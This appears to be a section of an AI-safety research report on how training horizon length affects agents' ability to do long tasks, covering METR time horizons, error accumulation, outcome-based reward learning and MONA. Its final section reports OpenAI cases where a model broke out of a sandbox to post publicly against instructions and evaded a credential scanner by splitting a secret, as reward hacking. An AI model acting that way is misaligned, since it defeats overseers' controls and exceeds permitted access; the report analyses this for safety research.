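How much an agent must generalize to do long tasks depends on how the developer shortens the training horizon. Under MONA, an agent can still practise the late stages of a long task during training, whereas an agent trained only on short tasks first encounters them in deployment.

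### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known evidence that models can do long tasks comes from METR. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays experts to attempt each task and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

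$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human expert needs for the task, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the model's results. Success becomes less likely as $t$ grows. The 50% time horizon is the value of $t$ at which the predicted chance of success is one half, which happens when $\log t = a/b$.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure. It put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours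 literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 depending only on how cheating is treated.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through to the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting Opus 4.6 anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

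In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, this update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still growing exponentially.

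METR tests finished models and measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, so none of these figures is an optimization horizon. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. An agent four times as fast as a person would finish a 12-hour task in 3 hours, so a developer could have trained it on whole tasks of that size without very long episodes. A 12-hour time horizon therefore doesn't show that a model can do tasks longer than the ones it trained on.

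METR's results are still useful here because of how it defines a task. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since the problems could be divided among many people. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. So models with long time horizons can do work that doesn't split into independent pieces. An overseer might still be able to judge such work step by step, in order.

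### What developers disclose about episode length

We would have to know how long the training episodes were to tell whether this skill carried over from shorter tasks. Episode length is usually also the optimization horizon, because nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor to 1.

The clearest public case is DeepSeek-R1, an openly released reasoning model trained largely on problems with checkable answers. Each episode was one written answer, which could include thousands of words of reasoning, and the main reward depended on whether the final result was right. The environment gave no response until the model finished, so the whole answer was one step under this report's definition.

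The training horizons of agents that work for hours are harder to determine. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was trained for long-running tasks and disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI says that such models may act on their own for hours, days or weeks, but doesn't give the length of the training episodes, the number of steps or the discount factor. It also hasn't published the training horizon of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

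Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the MONA blog post, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that he doesn't expect developers to do reinforcement learning over year-long episodes. He suggested "a week or a month at most", speaking for himself and not for Google. One practical reason to believe this is that long episodes give training very few results to learn from for the computing power they use. One copy of an agent running without a break finishes 52 week-long episodes a year, compared with 8,760 hour-long ones.

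OpenAI does report one ability that failed to carry over. Its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and they stayed aligned for longer after OpenAI trained them specifically to remember. It also found that tests written for models that work over shorter periods missed some of the new model's failures. Neither finding shows that the training needed a long optimization horizon. An overseer can judge at step 500 whether an agent is still following an instruction, so a horizon of 1 might be enough, provided the training runs are long.

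### How accuracy falls as the steps add up

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the simplest argument for carry-over. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, errors are independent and the model never corrects one. The number of steps at which its chance of a perfect run falls to $s$ is then

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With an even chance of success ($s = 0.5$), a model that gets each step right 90% of the time can complete a task of about 7 steps. At 99% the task can be 69 steps long, and at 99.9% it can be 693. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, yet it lets the model do tasks ten times as long. If task length depended only on per-step accuracy, developers could produce agents that do long tasks by training only on single steps.

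To test it, Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs no planning or knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns, which corresponds to at most about 95% accuracy per turn.

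Accuracy per turn also got worse as the run went on, which breaks the formula's main assumption. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. Even with a perfect history, smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone does some harm. With more errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even in models with over 200 billion parameters that had almost no trouble with length alone. Past mistakes make new ones more likely, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

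This matters for short-task training because a short episode leaves little room for the agent's own errors to accumulate. But the effect can be remedied without distant rewards. Deleting earlier turns from the model's input reduced it, and versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering didn't show it at all, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations, which the experiment can't separate. Reinforcement learning may have made these models aim at success instead of continuing the earlier pattern, or the models may ignore earlier answers because their earlier reasoning is no longer in their input.

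A second experiment put many additions into one turn and looked for the largest number a model could manage with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Additions in one turn |
|---|---|
| Large models answering directly, without reasoning | 6 at most |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

If errors are independent, GPT-5 makes about one mistake in every 10,000 additions. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at four additions, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100. R1 learned from rewards on single answers, and it can carry out a long chain of additions within one answer. This is decent evidence that training with a horizon of one step can produce long, careful work if the work fits in that step.

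It is less clear how much of the gain came from the training, since ordinary models also improve a lot when prompted to write out their reasoning. The task is also far simpler than real work. The researchers gave the model the plan, each step had only one right answer, and nothing the model did changed what came next. They did find self-conditioning on three more realistic sets of agent tasks. But they trained no models themselves, so the study measures how well existing models perform as tasks get longer, without varying the length of the tasks those models were trained on.

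### Longer tasks and different tasks

Human time is an uneven guide to how hard a task is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An agent that has mastered tasks of a few minutes may progress easily to tasks ten times as long, but have more difficulty extending its range beyond that.

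OpenAI has published success rates for its own research work, which are closer to real use. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated share of tasks that agents completed alone changed like this between March and October:

| Human time needed | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Doubling task length from three hours to six lowered success rates much less than it would have if every hour of work carried the same independent risk of failure. In that case, a six-hour task would be like two three-hour tasks in a row, and the success rate would have fallen from 46% to about 21% in October and from 23% to about 5% in March. The actual six-hour rates were 35% and 13%, respectively.

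The likely reason is that failures cluster in certain tasks. METR saw this with GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Task length probably isn't the main cause of these differences.

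Judgement seems to be the hardest skill to transfer from short tasks to long ones. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has to take long. According to the same report, reinforcement learning has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction.

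Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do on real jobs. He says benchmarks leave out the messy parts of real work because a machine has to be able to score the tasks. On his reading of OpenAI's figures, the length of task its agents could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than paid work and found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the result as a whole. But the task lengths OpenAI reported at lower success rates at least doubled in seven months, so progress doesn't appear to have stalled.

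This suggests that training with a short horizon sacrifices little performance on long tasks that a program can check along the way. There is much less reason to think a short horizon is enough for research judgement. A longer horizon wouldn't automatically help there either, because it adds rewards that arrive late, and for research judgement even those are poor.

### Learning from results or from steps

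Developers who train on long tasks must choose between scoring the final result and scoring each step. If learning from final scores were hopelessly inefficient on long tasks, performance alone would push developers toward scoring each step, and they would need no separate safety motive to use the safer method. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove a result in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that weakens this hope.

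The idea is that totals from enough different runs reveal what the steps were worth. Suppose an agent first reads the documentation or guesses, then tests its program or skips the tests, and what each action earns doesn't depend on the other. Three runs give these totals:

| First action | Second action | Total |
|---|---|---|
| reads | tests | 0.9 |
| guesses | tests | 0.5 |
| reads | skips | 0.6 |

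Reading is worth 0.4 more than guessing, and testing is worth 0.3 more than skipping. A run that guesses and skips should therefore earn 0.2, although nobody has tried that combination or labelled any individual step. Jia and colleagues do this at scale, using least squares to choose the step rewards whose sums best match the observed totals. Any standard method that learns from recorded runs can then train on these estimates.

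Theorem 1 limits how wrong those estimates can make the value of a policy $\pi$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\right| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the true expected total reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the total predicted from the estimated step rewards, $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of recorded runs and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The sign $\lesssim$ omits a constant. $C$, which measures coverage, is the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes some action in some state more often than the recorded runs do.

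Jia and colleagues show that it is enough for the data to cover individual steps, which $C$ measures. Learning from step scores usually needs the same kind of coverage. Earlier reasoning suggested that the data had to cover whole runs, which quickly becomes impossible as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has ten steps with two actions each, the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier actions, and the recorded runs choose at random. A policy that always picks the first action takes it twice as often as the data does at each step, so $C$ is 2, but its complete run appears in only one recording in 1,024. With 100 steps, $C$ would still be 2, but the chance that a recording contains the complete run would be less than one in $10^{30}$.

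Learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from steps "up to polynomial factors in horizon", but those factors can be large. To keep the bound fixed, the number of runs $n$ has to grow with $H^3$, where $H$ is the number of steps. Going from 20 steps to 2,000 would therefore require a million times as many runs. This is an upper bound, and training may need far fewer runs in practice, but the theorem doesn't rule out long-task training being too expensive. In that case, developers would still have to rely on generalization from shorter tasks.

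The result is also less relevant to short horizons than its title might suggest, because both kinds of learner in the theorem try to maximize the total reward over the whole task. They differ only in whether they see the step scores. MONA, unlike both, leaves later rewards out. The theorem also assumes that the final score is the sum of the true step rewards. If a hack raises the final score, the same method will learn to value the hack.

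Step scores computed from later results, the cheap substitute for human labels described earlier, can be defined in two natural ways. The Q-value is the total reward to expect after an action if the model's usual policy takes over. The advantage is the Q-value minus what the usual policy would have earned from that point anyway. Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage is a sound step reward and that the Q-value can be misleading.

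An invented two-step task shows the difference. The usual policy starts with X and earns 6, and all reward arrives at the end:

| First choice | Usual policy finishes | Best finish | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 8 | 6 + 8 = 14 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Y | 2 | 10 | 2 + 10 = 12 | −4 + 8 = 4 |

Y leads to the best result, 10. An agent that maximizes the sum of Q-values picks X, because that sum counts the expected reward twice. An agent that maximizes the sum of advantages correctly picks Y, because that sum always equals the final reward minus 6.

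Training on the advantage works only if it sums the advantages over the whole task. If it credits each step with only that step's advantage, X scores 0 and Y scores −4, so the agent starts with X and ends with 8. Approval based on an expert's follow-up has the same limitation, as discussed earlier.

The theorem removes one reason for developers to pay for step labels. Final results are usually cheaper to collect, and if models learn nearly as well from them, a company that cares only about performance will use them wherever it can. The remaining reasons to use an overseer's approval would be for safety, and for tasks where nobody can score the final result well.

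### Carry-over also helps exploits

Soares's argument about persistence also applies to generalization from short tasks to long ones. If an agent trained on short tasks learns skills that also work on long ones, it can use those skills for long exploits too. Training with a short horizon removes the training reward for such exploits but leaves the agent able to plan them.

OpenAI's long-running model had plenty of that ability. OpenAI tested it internally on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask for a submission on GitHub. It was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then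 submitted its work publicly.

On another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program ran. It openly described this as a way around the scanner. OpenAI notes that each step could look acceptable alone. This case is a reward hack that required setup, while the first is closer to overstepping for the sake of the job. Both relied on the persistence that OpenAI had wanted from the model.

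These cases show that the ability exists and can appear where it isn't wanted. It is unclear whether it carried over from short tasks, because OpenAI hasn't said how long the training episodes were. The same question remains open for the Hugging Face attack.

Shah thinks that training on week-long episodes should by default teach an agent to grab whatever raises its score within a week, not to plan a world takeover. He considers it plausible, though not likely, that a habit of deceiving people on short tasks would generalise to long ones, and he knows of no argument that rules it out. His view concerns what an agent wants, which a short horizon probably does influence. But an agent with no long-range goal of its own can still carry out a long exploit if a user's goal calls for one, as the NanoGPT case suggests.

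How a developer shortens the horizon also matters. MONA could train the hack out of the Camera Dropbox network only because the hack was available during training. An agent trained on long tasks but rewarded only for near-term results will sometimes start a long hack and get no reward for it. An agent trained only on short tasks can't attempt the long hack, so training neither rewards nor discourages it. What that agent does with its planning skill on a longer job depends on how its habits generalise.
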